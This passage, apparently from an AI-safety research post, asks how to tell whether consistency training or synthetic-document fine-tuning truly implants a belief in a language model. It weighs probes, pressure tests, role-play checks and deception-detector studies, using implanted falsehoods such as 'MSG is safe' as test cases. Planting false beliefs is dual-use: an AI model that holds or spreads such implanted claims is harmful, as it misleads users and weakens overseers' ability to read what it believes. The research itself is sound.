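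Researchers have only partly run the generality test on consistency-trained models. Chua et al. and Irpan et al. tested new cues and question sets, but not practical tasks that depended on a particular answer. In Luo et al.'s guessing game, the yes-or-no answers stayed contradictory after training, which is the closest result to a failure. The closest to a success is in *Self-CTRL*, where self-reports improved on imaginary coins that were not used in training.

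A test on MSG could have the model estimate how many customers a large restaurant would lose each year by cooking with it, and write code that flags risky ingredients on a menu. If the estimate and the code both treated MSG as harmless before training, that would favour the revealing hypothesis. If they did so only after training, that would favour installing. If only the ten direct answers changed, that would favour imitating. If the code changed but a Korean version of the same request still produced a warning, that would suggest masking. Slocum and colleagues found that facts implanted through English documents carried over to Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, so changing the language is a fair test.

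### Surviving a challenge

These studies cover pressure better than the other two tests. Chua and colleagues' cue "Are you sure?" is almost the same as the challenge used on the historical personas, and BCT greatly reduced the cue's effect even though the training didn't include it. The new facts in Xu and colleagues' study also held up much better under peer pressure after the consistency step.

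Passing this test is weaker evidence of belief for a consistency-trained model than for one trained on synthetic documents. A model trained on cake recipes and bakery manuals gets no practice at resisting objections, so defending 450°F in a debate goes beyond what it was directly trained to do. BCT trains a model to ignore attempts to change its answer, so resisting another attempt may just be the same trained behavior.

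The content control from the role-play study would help distinguish belief from stubbornness. Researchers could insert "MSG is safe" into the conversation as the model's own statement, challenge it, and then do the same with "MSG is dangerous". A model that believes one of these claims should defend it and drop the other. A model that defends both has learned to be stubborn, and a lower biased reasoning rate could easily hide this. Imran and colleagues saw a sign of this stubbornness when BCT made GPT OSS 20B more likely to defend a wrong answer inserted as its own.

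None of these experiments used the system prompt that tells a model its training included something false. An experimenter could adapt it to consistency training by telling the model that recent fine-tuning had made its answers uniform and asking what it actually thinks. If the model again answered no to exactly the four wordings that got a no before training, its old tendencies had survived, as the masking hypothesis predicts. If it kept answering yes, training could have either revealed or installed the belief, and the earlier results on distant reasoning would be needed to tell which.

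### Looking like a known fact

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* did not use a truth probe, so the third test remains to be run on its models.

Interpreting the size of the change requires knowing the starting score. Persona fine-tuning moved the probe score by only 0.05, which counts against belief because the claims started in the lower half of the scale. An equally small rise after consistency training would fit the revealing hypothesis if the claim already scored close to 1, and the imitating hypothesis if it started at 0.2.

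Researchers could extend the comparison with Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe. They could take 20 questions where consistency training led the model to settle on the true answer, 20 where it settled on a false one, and 20 that it had always answered consistently, then train the probe to tell true from false across them. If the probe cannot identify the newly settled falsehoods, the network represents them much as it represents ordinary knowledge. If it can, the model may still believe them, for the same reason as with the surprised-sounding documents.

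An even simpler standard would compare three copies of one model. One copy learns from synthetic documents that MSG is safe, another learns to play a food writer who thinks so, and a third has consistency training on the ten wordings. Comparing the third copy with the other two on each test would be more informative than any score on its own.

### Beliefs that change with the context or the role

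All these tests infer what a model believes from how it responds in a particular situation. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this inference is unreliable because a prompt can change a language model's beliefs as well as its statements. They told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Alibaba's model Qwen. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning, and stopped only when given convincing contrary evidence or something close to a jailbreak. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so they think the plain statement changed what Gemini believed about itself.

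In other cases the model seems to be acting. In one test, it plays a secret service agent who is guarding documents beneath the White House and must answer the President's question about a possible break-in. Gemini replied with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When told to stop role-playing after prompts from the same test set, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini again.

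When a model affirms a claim in one context and denies it in another, it may be lying, playing a part, or believing different things at different times. Smith and colleagues say that implanting the belief by SDF does not remove this difficulty, because researchers still have to find out whether the model believes the claim, using the same methods as for any other model. They expect a belief's robustness across contexts to depend mostly on its subject and only a little on its origin. If so, after the same consistency training, a model's answer about the capital of France could be robust and its answer about an obscure additive fragile.

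One reply is that researchers can test for role-play. Slocum and colleagues told an untrained model to pretend that a false fact was true, then put it in scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm. It abandoned the pretence much more often than SDF models abandoned the same facts, at least for subtle errors and past events. In the persona study, models withdrew a character's errors without dropping the character, which is another sign of role-play. A claim's probe score also predicted whether the model would defend it. Models defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. The link is weak, with a correlation of 0.21, but it held for 14 of the 15 personas, and agreement between a probe and a challenge is harder to explain as acting than either result alone.

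Smith and colleagues look to actions for evidence of belief. If a person says a safe is empty and then hides the key, hiding the key is better evidence of what they believe than any statement. A chatbot does little except make statements, but a coding agent makes choices that can contradict what it says. Even then, predicting an action from a belief requires knowing the agent's goals. An animal near food is probably hungry, but a language model's goals are much less certain, so an unexpected action may reflect an unexpected goal rather than an unexpected belief. Slocum and colleagues' oven code is a step towards evidence from actions, although writing code in a conversation is still close to making a statement.

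A more deflationary reply is to stop looking for a single verdict. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* describes language models as having a collection of belief-like behavioural tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. On this view, a model can pass a test of belief in one setting and fail in another, with no hidden fact about which result was right. This is close to Schwitzgebel's account of in-between cases, and it fits the model that used the inverse cube law in calculations but rejected it in writing. The drawback is that "did the training create a belief?" becomes a question about how many tendencies changed, and of which kinds.

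A model that holds a belief should also be somewhat sensitive to context. When Slocum and colleagues simulated a web search that returned a full description of the real world, SDF models often gave up the implanted fact. This alone could mean either that the belief was shallow or that the model was open to evidence. But when the search returned the false description, it swayed the untrained model about as strongly, even though that model knew the true fact. The result is therefore better evidence of how readily models defer to authoritative text than of anything particular to implanted beliefs. The same deference would complicate any attempt to test a consistency-trained model with new evidence.

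Smith and colleagues accept that questioning a model is often enough to establish what it believes in a given context, if its answers stay consistent when the questions are rephrased. Consistency training makes this check much less useful, because it trains the model to give consistent answers across rephrasings. Varying the role the model plays is a better test, because a good answer should change with the role. A model that believes MSG is safe should be able to play a 1970s doctor who blames MSG for headaches, condemn it in character, and say again that it is safe when the scene ends. A model that insists MSG is safe throughout the scene has learned a rule about what to say when MSG comes up.
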